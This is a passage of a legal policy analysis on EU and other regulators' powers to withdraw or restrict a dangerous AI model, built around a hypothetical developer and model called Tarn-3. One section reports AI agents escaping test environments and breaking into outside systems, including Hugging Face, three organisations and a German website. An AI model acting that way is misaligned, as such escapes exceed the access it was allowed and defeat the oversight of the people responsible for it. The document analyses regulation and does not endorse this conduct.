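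Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights that sellers of other products have under the EU's general law on market surveillance. Tarn would therefore have at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposed a measure, unless the matter was too urgent. The Commission would have to justify the 24-hour deadline in Friday's letter and hear Tarn promptly after imposing the measure.

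Tarn could also use this time to negotiate. If it offers during a structured dialogue to install new safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding by decision and close the matter. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) compares such offers to the commitments that companies make to end competition investigations. Making an offer may be Tarn's least burdensome way to end the case. If Tarn later broke its promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

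The last step is a fine, which the European Commission's *Article 101*, incorporating the July 2026 amendments, caps at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This cap applies to breaches of the Act, failures to supply information or access, and failures to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. Article 101 does not contain the lower ceiling of 1 percent that Christoph gives for refusing information or access. If Tarn's only income is $4 million a day from Tarn-3, the maximum fine would be about $44 million, or eleven days' income.

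The Commission must first send Tarn its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The March draft, described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), allowed only 14 days, and CCIA Europe had wanted at least four weeks. The Commission must then study the reply and write a decision that can withstand a court challenge, so a fine is unlikely to arrive in time to influence what Tarn does this weekend.

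### Whether a "request" is an order

Tarn's lawyers would probably begin with the verb in Article 93. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" measures. The articles on information and access expressly oblige a company to comply, but Article 93 does not. The Future of Life Institute suggests that the duty to comply comes from Article 53(3), which requires developers to cooperate with the Commission. That is a rather thin basis on its own, because cooperating with an investigator does not obviously include withdrawing a product whenever the investigator asks.

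The fining power is better evidence that the request is binding. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a requested measure, even if the company has broken no other rule. Under the EU treaties a recommendation has no binding force, so a letter that a company can be fined $44 million for ignoring is not a recommendation. EU judges also consider an act's effects, not just its title, when deciding whether it is binding. A request that names Tarn, describes what it must do and sets a deadline is therefore an order in substance. It is also self-executing, because no judge has to endorse it first.

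The Commission would still be wise to issue the request as a formal decision, which the treaties make binding on the company it names. The implementing regulation provides for a decision when the Commission wants access to a model but does not specify the form of a request to withdraw a model. If Tarn received only an email from an official, it could argue that the email was one more step in the dialogue and that the time limit for challenging it had never started.

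Article 93 lets the Commission request a restriction on a model, but if Tarn refuses, the Act gives the Commission no way to remove the model itself. The Next Web therefore overstated the power when it reported that the Commission can "block market access". In September, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models in the European market and that its powers extend no further than fines. This understates the Commission's authority to request a restriction, but he is right that fines are its only means of coercion.

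### Interim measures and daily penalties

The nearest European equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's emergency order is in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which lets the Commission "order interim measures", including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and if it has made a prima facie finding (based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken that Act.

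The last condition applies only to the Commission, which must point to a breach of a rule, while a US Secretary would have to show only an imminent catastrophic risk. Showing a breach is probably not difficult for Tarn-3, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks, and a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon is good evidence that its developer has not done so. The Commission's interim power also has no stated time limit, whereas the American provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.

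CCIA Europe argued in April that the Commission had no right to create this power. The AI Act allows an implementing regulation to set out arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Such a regulation can fill in details of the Act but cannot add to it, and taking a product off the market is more than a detail. CCIA Europe also said that existing law gave authorities interim powers only over AI systems. It asked the Commission to delete the clause or at least require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but the Commission did neither. Its complaint that the clause includes no right to be heard is weaker, because Article 94 of the Act provides one.

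The Commission can reasonably cite the *Camera Care* case of 1980, in which the Court of Justice allowed it to take interim measures in competition cases even though the competition rules of the time did not mention them. The judges reasoned that the Commission's final decisions would be ineffective if it could do nothing in the meantime. However, those rules let the Commission *require* companies to end an infringement. If Article 93 also lets it order withdrawal, allowing interim orders seems a modest step. If Article 93 only lets it request withdrawal, the Commission has given itself a stronger power for emergencies than the legislature gave it for ordinary cases, and a court could easily annul an order made under that power.

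Even a valid interim order might carry no penalty for disobedience. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention one ordered under the implementing regulation. The Commission could address this by citing both Article 93 and the implementing regulation in the same decision, so that disobeying the interim order would also mean refusing an Article 93 request.

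The Commission probably cannot impose daily penalties, which accumulate for as long as a company disobeys. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation limits the time for collecting one, but no provision on general-purpose models gives the Commission power to impose one. The phrase may be left over from another law. EU courts require a clear legal basis for a penalty, so they would be unlikely to infer this power from a passing mention.

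In other fields, the legislature expressly gave the Commission these tools. The table compares the rules on general-purpose models with those in the Digital Services Act (online platforms), the Digital Markets Act (dominant digital companies) and ordinary competition law.

| | AI Act (general-purpose models) | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to end a breach | Request | Order | Order | Order |
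| Interim measures | Only in the implementing regulation | In the law itself | In the law itself | In the law itself |
| Daily penalties | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Usual maximum fine, as a share of annual turnover | 3% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

The Commission may not use a power even when it expressly has it. Mondaq's *AI Tools Under The Antitrust Spotlight* reports that the Commission had used its modern competition-law power to impose interim measures in only one case before December 2025, when it considered them against Meta over a policy that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. Daily penalties at the usual rate would cost Tarn up to $200,000 a day, while leaving the model online would bring in $4 million a day.

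### One court for the decision, another for the money

To contest the Commission's decision, Tarn must ask the General Court in Luxembourg, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul it. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives Tarn a little over two months to do so. On technical matters, such as how much help Tarn-3 gives an amateur, the judges usually intervene only if the Commission has made a manifest error. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

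The General Court could annul a request to withdraw Tarn-3, but it could not replace it with a milder one, such as a request to block biology questions. Article 101 does, however, let the court cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a company that contests a fine runs some risk of a larger one.

National judges cannot annul the decision, because the Court of Justice held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that only the EU courts may declare an EU act invalid. A national judge who doubts an act's validity can refer the question to the Court of Justice. But a company that clearly could have challenged a decision in the EU courts and let the deadline pass normally cannot argue later in a national court that the decision is invalid. This rule has much the same effect as the FRONTIER Act's ban on collateral challenges to a final order.

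Under Article 278 TFEU, bringing a case does not suspend the decision. The court can grant a suspension if the applicant has a reasonable case, would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and has the balance of interests in its favour. Tarn would struggle to show irreparable harm from lost income alone, because EU judges generally consider that money can make up for it later, unless the loss threatens the company's survival. It would have a stronger argument if it could show that it could never win back the customers it lost. These conditions are still more generous than the text of the FRONTIER Act, which would allow a stay only if the court found the order unlawful. If Tarn won, it could also seek damages from the EU, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, which few companies manage to do.

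National courts become involved when the Commission wants to collect a fine. Suppose Tarn has a bank account in Munich and refuses to pay. Under Article 299 TFEU, the Commission takes its decision to an authority that the German government has designated. The authority checks that the decision is authentic and attaches an order for enforcement. The Commission can then proceed against the account under German civil procedure, like a creditor who has won a lawsuit. Tarn can complain to a German court if the bailiffs act improperly, for instance by seizing somebody else's property, but it cannot argue there that the testers were wrong. The implementing regulation mentions that a national court may suspend enforcement, but under the treaty only the EU's own court can suspend it on the ground that the fine may be unlawful.

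This resembles the way courts enforce an arbitration award. The winner can take the award to a country where the loser has assets, and the court there will enforce it without hearing the dispute again. The Commission's decision is even easier to enforce, because the German authority checks only its authenticity, whereas a court can refuse to enforce an award for a few serious defects, such as an unfair hearing. The comparison calls for caution, though, because an arbitrator is supposed to be neutral between the parties, while the Commission investigates the company, decides the case and sets the fine. The light check in Munich is defensible because Tarn can get a full review in Luxembourg.

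Article 299 applies only to decisions that impose "a pecuniary obligation", so it would not help the Commission enforce a request to withdraw Tarn-3. The Commission could not ask a judge in Munich to have the servers switched off or to punish Tarn's managers for contempt. This distinction makes some practical sense because a bailiff can take money from an account without the debtor's help, whereas stopping a model may require work on servers in several countries and a way of checking the result. But the withdrawal request is the more urgent part of the decision, and it has the weaker remedy. If Tarn paid its fine and kept selling the model, the Commission could only begin another fining procedure, with new preliminary findings and another 21 days for a reply.

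Under the earlier Digital Services Act, when a platform persists in a seriously harmful breach and other powers have failed, the Commission can ask the national regulator to seek a court order temporarily blocking access to the service. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not include a similar power.

### The cases against Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. OpenAI had revealed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson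 said OpenAI had also sent a report on agents that had taken over a German website that spring, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

So far the Commission has followed the usual order. Its officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of July, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It later sent each company two information requests and received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. When Bloomberg's story appeared, a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

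Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, not towards taking a model off the market. They might make an emergency restriction harder, because Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation permits interim measures "before opening proceedings" and does not mention interim measures once proceedings are open. The Commission could still make an Article 93 request. But a request for better safeguards against systemic risk would need an evaluation first, and neither Bloomberg nor KultureGeek mentions one.

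The companies' main defence would be Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development of models before they reach the market. The July 2026 amendments, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed other parts of that article but not the exemption. According to MLex, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. The exemption would not cover tests on any Claude model that was already on sale in the EU.

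The Commission has suggested more than one way around the exemption. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading is intuitive but fits the wording of the law poorly, because placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially, and a company that loses control of a model is not supplying it.

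Another possibility is that internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that it might. The Act's preamble gives this some support. It exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which implies that some internal uses are covered. A model that engineers use to run a commercial service might qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that a model undergoing a security test does. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

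The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test a model on Hugging Face. Under a strict reading, a company that deliberately tries its model on the public would have to follow the Act, but one that lets its model escape by accident would not. A judge might look for a way to avoid that absurd result, though companies facing fines are entitled to rely on the words of the law.

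The Commission's best argument concerns the companies' risk assessments more than the escaped models. Both companies already sell powerful models in the EU, and Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from development. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies would reply that internal research is exempt from the Act and so cannot breach Article 55. But if they also used the same faulty methods to assess models already on sale, the exemption would not cover that failure, and the escapes would be evidence of it.

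This approach would also help with timing. All the known incidents in these cases took place before the Commission's fining power began on 2 August 2026. The duties had already applied for a year, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before that date. A failure that continued into the autumn would avoid this problem.

The AI Office has limited staff for such arguments. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 people in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Fines would also have political consequences. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price".

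Tarn could not use the research exemption for Tarn-3, which is already on sale, but the part of Friday's order about its own engineers would still be vulnerable. Under Article 93, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model concerns its availability on the market, so Tarn could remove Tarn-3 from its website and the cloud but keep using it internally. To stop that, the Commission would have to request a ban on internal use as a safeguard against systemic risk, and show that the danger came from Tarn's engineers as well as its customers.

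## How other regulators' orders gain the force of a court

The European Commission can order Tarn to withdraw Tarn-3, but it cannot ask a judge to enforce that order. Older regulators have more ways to involve a court. The US labour board's orders cannot be enforced until a court adopts them. American consumer and aviation regulators issue orders that bind without a judge, and go to court only if somebody disobeys. British and Irish regulators can do much on their own authority, but need a judge's prior approval for some of their most drastic or urgent measures.

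### Orders that wait for a court

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects American workers' right to organise, can order an employer to reinstate people it sacked for joining a union. An employer faces no penalty for ignoring the order. Under Title 29, § 160 of the US Code, the Board must petition a federal court of appeals to enforce it. If the court agrees, it issues a decree, and an employer that disobeys the decree is in contempt of court.

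Before a case reaches the court of appeals, the Board issues a complaint and gives at least five days' notice of a hearing. An administrative law judge at the agency hears the witnesses and proposes an order. If nobody objects within 20 days, the proposed order becomes the Board's own. If someone does, the Board decides whether a violation is more likely than not. The court of appeals does not hear the witnesses again. It accepts the Board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and it normally ignores any objection that the employer failed to raise before the Board.

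Under the statute, going to court does not stay the Board's order, but a stay would have little to suspend because disobeying the order carries no penalty yet. Even defeating an employer's challenge may not make the order enforceable. In a decision published by Justia, an appeals court explained that the Board could not put its order into effect after the court had upheld it unless the court also entered a decree of enforcement.

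The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has long thought this wasteful. ACUS's *Judicial Enforcement of Orders of the NLRB* (1969) compared the statutes governing a range of agencies and found that only the NLRB's orders were not self-enforcing. ACUS's recommendation, *Judicial Enforcement of Orders of the National Labor Relations Board*, objected that the extra proceedings produced only "delay rather than added protection". This criticism is stronger for uncontested orders, which the Board also needs a court to enforce, than for disputed ones. According to the NLRB's *Enforce Orders*, appeals courts decide about 65 of its cases a year, nearly 80 percent of them in its favour. In most of the rest, the need for court enforcement presumably spared an employer from obeying an order that a court then rejected or changed.

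Congress knew that the procedure was slow, so it allowed the Board to ask a federal district court for a temporary injunction once the Board has issued a complaint. The injunction lasts while the Board's own case continues. In the dispute that led to the US Supreme Court's *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024), Starbucks fired several workers who were organising a union at a shop in Memphis in February 2022. A judge granted an injunction six months later, on 18 August. The Board's own case was still pending more than two years after the firings. Some of the delay in getting an injunction comes from inside the agency. A regional director must write a memorandum to the general counsel, who must recommend an injunction to the Board, which must then approve the request.

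When a charge involves certain union boycotts or strikes and the agency's investigator has reasonable cause to believe it, the responsible official *must* ask a court for an injunction, though the judge can still refuse. A similar duty in the FRONTIER Act would make it harder for a President to defeat an order by having the Attorney General do nothing.

### Orders that bind without a court

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, used to need a court to enforce its orders in the same way. In 1938 Congress made the FTC's orders against unfair practices binding unless the company challenged them in time. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a company now has 60 days after service of an order to petition a court of appeals. If it doesn't petition, the order becomes final when the 60 days run out. If it does, most kinds of order still take effect on the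 sixtieth day unless the Commission or a court grants a stay. The main exception is orders to sell off parts of a business, which take effect only after court review ends.

A company that then disobeys can owe more than $53,000 per violation, at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The government sues for the money in a district court, which can also grant an injunction. Because the company has already had a chance to contest the order, it normally cannot do so in that lawsuit.

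Sixty days would be a long time to leave Tarn-3 running, but most of the delay comes earlier, because the FTC has to hold something like a trial inside the agency before it can issue a contested order. In September 2010, it filed a complaint against POM Wonderful, a pomegranate-juice company that advertised its drinks as a treatment for disease. It issued the order in January 2013. Two years later, an appeals court largely upheld the order but narrowed one part, so that some health claims would need one clinical trial instead of two.

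The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act much faster. If its Administrator believes that an air safety emergency requires immediate action, the aviation statute lets the Administrator issue an order with or without notice to the airlines. The agency must then immediately start a proceeding on the emergency. An airline can petition a court of appeals within 60 days. The court can stay the order for good cause, but it must accept findings of fact supported by substantial evidence.

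On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing all 157 people on board, less than five months after another 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators did so on 12 March. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave no basis for doing the same. New satellite data and evidence from the wreckage then suggested the two crashes were alike. On 13 March Elwell signed an emergency order grounding the aircraft, effective immediately. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the agency approved new pilot training.

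The power to issue an immediate order did not help officials decide any faster whether to issue one. In Tarn's case, the equivalent delay would fall between the testers' first worrying result and Friday's letter, and no rule about courts would shorten it. Unlike that letter, the FAA's order also allowed permits for flights without passengers, which left room for testing and repairs.

Airlines have a strong reason to obey, since the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificates they need to operate. If the FAA does so citing an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether one exists. The Board has five days to answer, and the whole appeal should be over within 60 days. The airline therefore gets an early hearing before somebody who did not make the original decision, which Tarn would not get under the FRONTIER Act.

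### Asking a judge for the strongest measure

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against social media, search engines and other online services. Ofcom can find a company in breach, tell it what to fix and fine it without going to court. But it needs a court order to cut a service off from the businesses that keep it running.

Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask a court for a "service restriction order" against companies that support the offending service, such as payment firms, search engines and advertising networks. If that would not prevent significant harm, Ofcom can seek a stronger order under section 146, which can require internet providers and app stores to impede access. These orders bind the intermediaries, so they can work even when the offender refuses to cooperate. An AI regulator with the same power could seek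 an order requiring Tarn's cloud provider to stop hosting Tarn-3, but the order would not affect copies on Tarn's own servers.

Ofcom has to show that the company has broken an enforceable requirement and is still breaking it. Usually it must also show that the company has ignored a formal decision or would be likely to, but not if the risk is serious enough. The judge must be satisfied that the order is proportionate and appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK, and must consider the rights of the company, the intermediaries and the users. If these conditions are met, the court "may" make the order, so the judge can still refuse.

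An interim order is easier to get. Under section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom has to show that a breach is likely, that the danger is too serious to wait for proof, and that a full application has a prima facie chance of success. It can apply without telling the company. Section 147 provides a similar interim order for blocking access. Neither procedure sets a deadline for the judge.

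Ofcom does not have to persuade a court before using its less drastic powers. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) describes how Meta, X and TikTok challenged notices requiring them to hand over information. On 30 October the court dismissed their claims. It considered only whether Ofcom's view of what information it needed was rational. It judged for itself whether the notices were proportionate, but the companies failed because they had not proved how much extra work the notices caused. To block a website, by contrast, Ofcom must supply the evidence itself. Officials acknowledged this in January, while they were investigating X over the image-editing features of its Grok chatbot. *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that they would not rule out applying to block X.

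Ofcom nearly asked a court to block a suicide forum linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Its investigation ran from March 2025 to April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *British regulator fines suicide forum over $1.6 million, warns of UK block* (2026). In May it fined the forum's provider £950,000 and gave it ten working days to comply. Ofcom also announced, in *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties*, that it was preparing a court application. The forum then improved the filter that kept out British visitors. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) concluded that the breach was no longer continuing in a way that would justify an application, although some people could still get in and the provider had not paid the fine.

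Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order, which would take effect automatically if the forum removed its filter, but found that the Act does not allow one. This is a serious weakness, because under a similar law Tarn could install a filter on the morning of the hearing and remove it a month later, and the regulator would have to prepare a new application. The threat of going to court did change the forum's behaviour, but 16 months after the investigation began, no judge had yet seen the case.

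The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) obtained a more lasting result against X in about a month. X had been using its European users' public posts to train Grok since 7 May 2024. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the DPC asked X to stop, or at least to postpone the next version of Grok, and X refused. In early August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* (Revised Acts, 2018), the first time it had used that section.

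Section 134 applies when the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights before it can finish its usual procedures. The court can make "any order that it considers appropriate", including a ban on using the data. If even a short wait would be too long, the DPC can apply to a judge with a sworn statement, without notifying the company. An interim order made this way lasts for up to seven working days. It takes effect as soon as the company hears of it, and an official can tell the company orally while handing over a copy.

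X called the orders that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) wanted "draconian" and denied breaking the law. But on 8 August, days after the DPC went to court, X gave the judge an undertaking, a formal promise, to suspend its use of the data, as The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported. The undertaking covered posts processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September X made the promise permanent, its lawyer said it had already deleted the data, and the judge struck out the case.

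Breaking an undertaking to a court is contempt, so the DPC got much of what an injunction would have given it without proving that X had broken the law. An undertaking would also fill the gap Ofcom found, because it still binds a company that has stopped the offending conduct. But X had been processing the data for three months by the time it gave the undertaking. The undertaking concerned the posts, and neither the DPC nor The Irish Times mentions any duty to withdraw or retrain a model already trained on them.

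The DPC can also ban the use of data by its own decision, but its ordinary decisions follow a long inquiry, so it went to court to save time. When it found that TikTok had unlawfully transferred data to China, it fined the company €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers, with effect after six months. TikTok's appeal automatically suspended the fine but not the order, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court: Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*. TikTok then persuaded the court to suspend the order as well.

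### The procedures compared

| | NLRB order | FTC order | FAA emergency order | Ofcom restriction order | DPC urgent application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Board, then a court of appeals | Commission; the government sues if the company disobeys | Administrator; the government sues if an airline disobeys | A court, at Ofcom's request | High Court, at the DPC's request |
| When obedience becomes compulsory | On the court's decree | Usually 60 days after service | At once | On the date the court sets | When the company hears of an interim order |
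| What the court examines | Legality, and whether substantial evidence supports the findings | The same, if the company petitions | The same, if an airline petitions | Continuing breach, harm and proportionality | Urgency and the need to protect people's rights |
| Who must persuade the court | The Board, with deference to its findings | The company, to overturn the order | The airline, to overturn the order | Ofcom | The DPC |
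| Main cause of delay | Hearings inside the agency, then the court | The trial inside the agency | Officials' own decision | The investigation | Talks before the application |
| Example | Over two years without a Board decision (Starbucks) | 28 months from complaint to order (POM) | Three days from crash to grounding | 16 months without an application (forum) | Days from application to undertaking (X) |

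These are examples, not averages, and some of the cases were much harder than others, but the court caused surprisingly little of the delay. The Starbucks, POM and forum cases each spent more than a year at the agency.

### When a judge must grant an injunction

If a company defies a self-executing order, the regulator still needs a court to enforce it, and the court may be free to refuse. American courts presume that they keep this discretion even when a statute appears to remove it.

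The leading case is *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944). During the Second World War, a department store in Washington broke federal price controls in thousands of sales. The trial judge found that the store had made honest mistakes, corrected them and worked hard to prevent more, so an injunction would achieve nothing. The government argued that the statute required one, because it provided that an injunction or other order "shall be granted" once the government proved a violation. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress would have spoken more plainly if it had wanted to break with centuries of judicial discretion.

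The US Supreme Court applied the same presumption to the labour board in the Starbucks case. Lower courts had been granting the Board temporary injunctions if it had "reasonable cause" to believe that an employer had broken the law. The Court held that the Board must instead meet the ordinary test, in which a judge asks whether the Board will probably win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, whether the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and whether an injunction would be in the public interest. Congress can change this test only by a clear command.

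The justices disagreed about how clear the command must be. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, treated *Hecht* as a case in which even "shall be granted" was not enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought this misleading, because the wartime statute had let judges choose an injunction "or other order" and its legislative history also favoured discretion. She thought "shall" might well be enough in a statute without those features. She also cited *TVA v. Hill* (1978), in which the Court held that the Endangered Species Act required it to stop a nearly finished dam that threatened a small fish.

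Under the FRONTIER Act, a court "shall issue" an injunction or similar order against a defiant developer. That wording is so close to the wartime statute's that it probably would not bind the judge by itself. But the bill also removes two of the usual requirements, irreparable harm and the inadequacy of monetary remedies. This helps the government a good deal, because the majority in Starbucks gave statutes that expressly remove a traditional requirement as examples of Congress changing the rules. Tarn could reply that Congress removed only two requirements and left the judge to weigh hardship and the public interest. On Justice Jackson's approach, Tarn could also rely on the words "or similar order", although any similar order would still have to require compliance.

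The judge's discretion would matter most in a case like *Hecht*. Suppose Tarn obeyed Friday's order but overlooked one server, which ran Tarn-3 for two hours before an engineer shut it down. Read literally, the bill would require an injunction. A judge might refuse one as pointless, and little harm would follow. If Tarn openly kept selling the model, a judge would be very unlikely to refuse under either reading. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "or similar order" and stating that the court has no discretion to deny relief.

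A self-executing order also makes the regulator's case easier to prove. The labour board must convince a judge that the employer probably broke the law, which is the main question in the dispute. In a lawsuit under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would only have to prove that Tarn disobeyed the order. It is much easier to show that a website is still answering questions than to show that its answers could help somebody build a weapon.

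One reason the Court gave for not deferring to the labour board was that a request for a temporary injunction contains only the preliminary views of the agency's lawyers. That reason applies less well to an emergency order, which contains a formal finding by the Secretary of Commerce.

### Which design suits a dangerous model

The labour board's procedure is too slow for Tarn-3. A temporary injunction takes six months, which is a large part of the model's commercial life, and by then a customer may have learned how to make a biological weapon, which a court ruling cannot undo. The FTC's procedure would be little better in an emergency. The realistic choice is between an order that binds at once, like the FAA's, and an urgent application to a judge, as in Ireland.

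The argument for immediate effect is that Tarn's lost income is a much smaller harm than the deaths a delay could cause. An immediate order also removes the developer's reason to stall. X refused the DPC's requests when they had no legal force, then gave in within days of facing a judge.

The US government has already used something close to an immediate order against a frontier model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, one of them released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a new filter to address the weakness that had worried officials, and restored full access on 1 July. The shutdown and repair took 19 days, and many courts need longer than that to schedule a hearing.

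The same episode shows why a judge should be involved. The government did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company may have been wrong on every point, but no independent person had to assess its objections before the models went offline. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models if it used a fair and transparent statutory process.

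Requiring a judge's approval first would force officials to put their evidence in a sworn statement and defend it to someone outside the government. Tarn would also risk contempt from the first day it disobeyed, because it would be defying a court.

A judge may not be able to learn much about a frontier model in one afternoon, and a judge who sees only the regulator's side may approve almost anything. The Grok case is mildly encouraging. According to the Data Protection Commission (2024), the judge found the matter urgent because X had apparently accepted that extra safeguards were necessary, yet had introduced them months after it began using the data. She could see this problem without understanding how Grok worked. Evidence about Tarn-3 might be harder to assess, especially if Tarn's experts and the government's disagreed about what an amateur could do with the model's advice.

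Changing the legal procedure would not help if nobody could carry out the order. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in about 80 percent of them nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the technical means were mostly missing in incidents involving AI agents, while legal authority or institutions were mostly missing in cases of informational, economic and societal harm. These figures are only a rough guide, because two language models classified the incidents and most of the incidents were presumably far less serious than a weapons risk. But they suggest that a regulator should make sure a developer can switch off a model before arguing over which official may order it.

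In a true emergency, the best arrangement is probably for the oversight body's order to bind Tarn on service but lapse unless a judge confirms it within seven working days, the longest an Irish interim order can last. The judge would ask whether the body had a plausible case and whether the danger was too serious to wait, much as a British judge does for an interim order under the Online Safety Act. A fuller review could follow. If the judge took until the last possible day and then refused to confirm Friday's order, Tarn would have lost about ten days' income, or $40 million, compared with the $180 million it could lose under a provisional order in the FRONTIER Act.

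An order to repair inadequate safeguards can usually wait longer. The FTC's rule would suit it fairly well. It gives a company a fixed period to comply or go to court, and suing does not automatically stay the order. The FTC's 60 days may be too long for a frontier model, and the agency would have to issue its order without the 28 months of proceedings that preceded the one against POM.

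## One designated court or any ordinary court

If an emergency order lapses unless a judge confirms it within a week, the oversight body needs to know which judge to ask. The legislature has to assign both the power to decide whether Friday's order is valid and the power to make Tarn obey it, and it could give them to different courts. Rulings on validity should be consistent, because it makes little sense for an order to be lawful in California and void in Texas. Enforcement needs to work across jurisdictions, because Tarn-3 may be running on servers in a dozen places.

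### Three arrangements

A legislature can give one court the power both to rule on an order's validity and to enforce it. It can also let one court rule on validity and allow any court to enforce the order, or leave both powers to whichever ordinary courts have jurisdiction.

| | One court for both | One court for validity, any court for enforcement | Any competent court for both |
|---|---|---|---|
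| Where Tarn challenges the order | The named court | The named court | Its home district, Washington, or wherever much of the dispute arose |
| Where the government sues if Tarn disobeys | The named court | Any court with jurisdiction over Tarn | Any court with jurisdiction over Tarn |
| Whether Tarn can dispute validity in that lawsuit | No, if the statute says so | No, if the statute clearly says so | Usually yes |
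| American example | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act | Price controls in the Second World War | One of the Pentagon's two measures against Anthropic |

The EU's system for fining developers is close to the middle column because only the courts in Luxembourg can annul a fine, while national authorities collect it.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers and others who challenge an emergency order to sue in the federal district court in Washington. Under the U.S. House text, a hospital in Ohio that relied on Tarn-3 would have to sue there too. The losing side would have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in the same city.

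The bill names no court for lawsuits over its disclosure duties, so the usual rules about where to sue would apply. The sponsors seem to have reserved the single designated court for orders where conflicting rulings would do the most damage.

Concentrating enforcement in Washington creates a problem that the drafters may have overlooked. A federal court generally has no power over a company with no connection to its area, unless Congress has authorised the court to summon defendants from anywhere in the country. In *Omni Capital v. Rudolf Wolff* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to supply that authority where the statute did not grant it, and section 8 does not grant it either. Tarn sells to customers in Washington, so it would have little basis for objecting. But suppose a small data-centre company in Iowa knows of the order and keeps running Tarn-3 for Tarn. The Washington court might have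 no power over the company, and the Attorney General could not sue in Iowa instead, because the Washington court's jurisdiction is exclusive. Adding a sentence to the bill that lets the court summon defendants nationwide would solve this.

### Enforcing an order without asking whether it is valid

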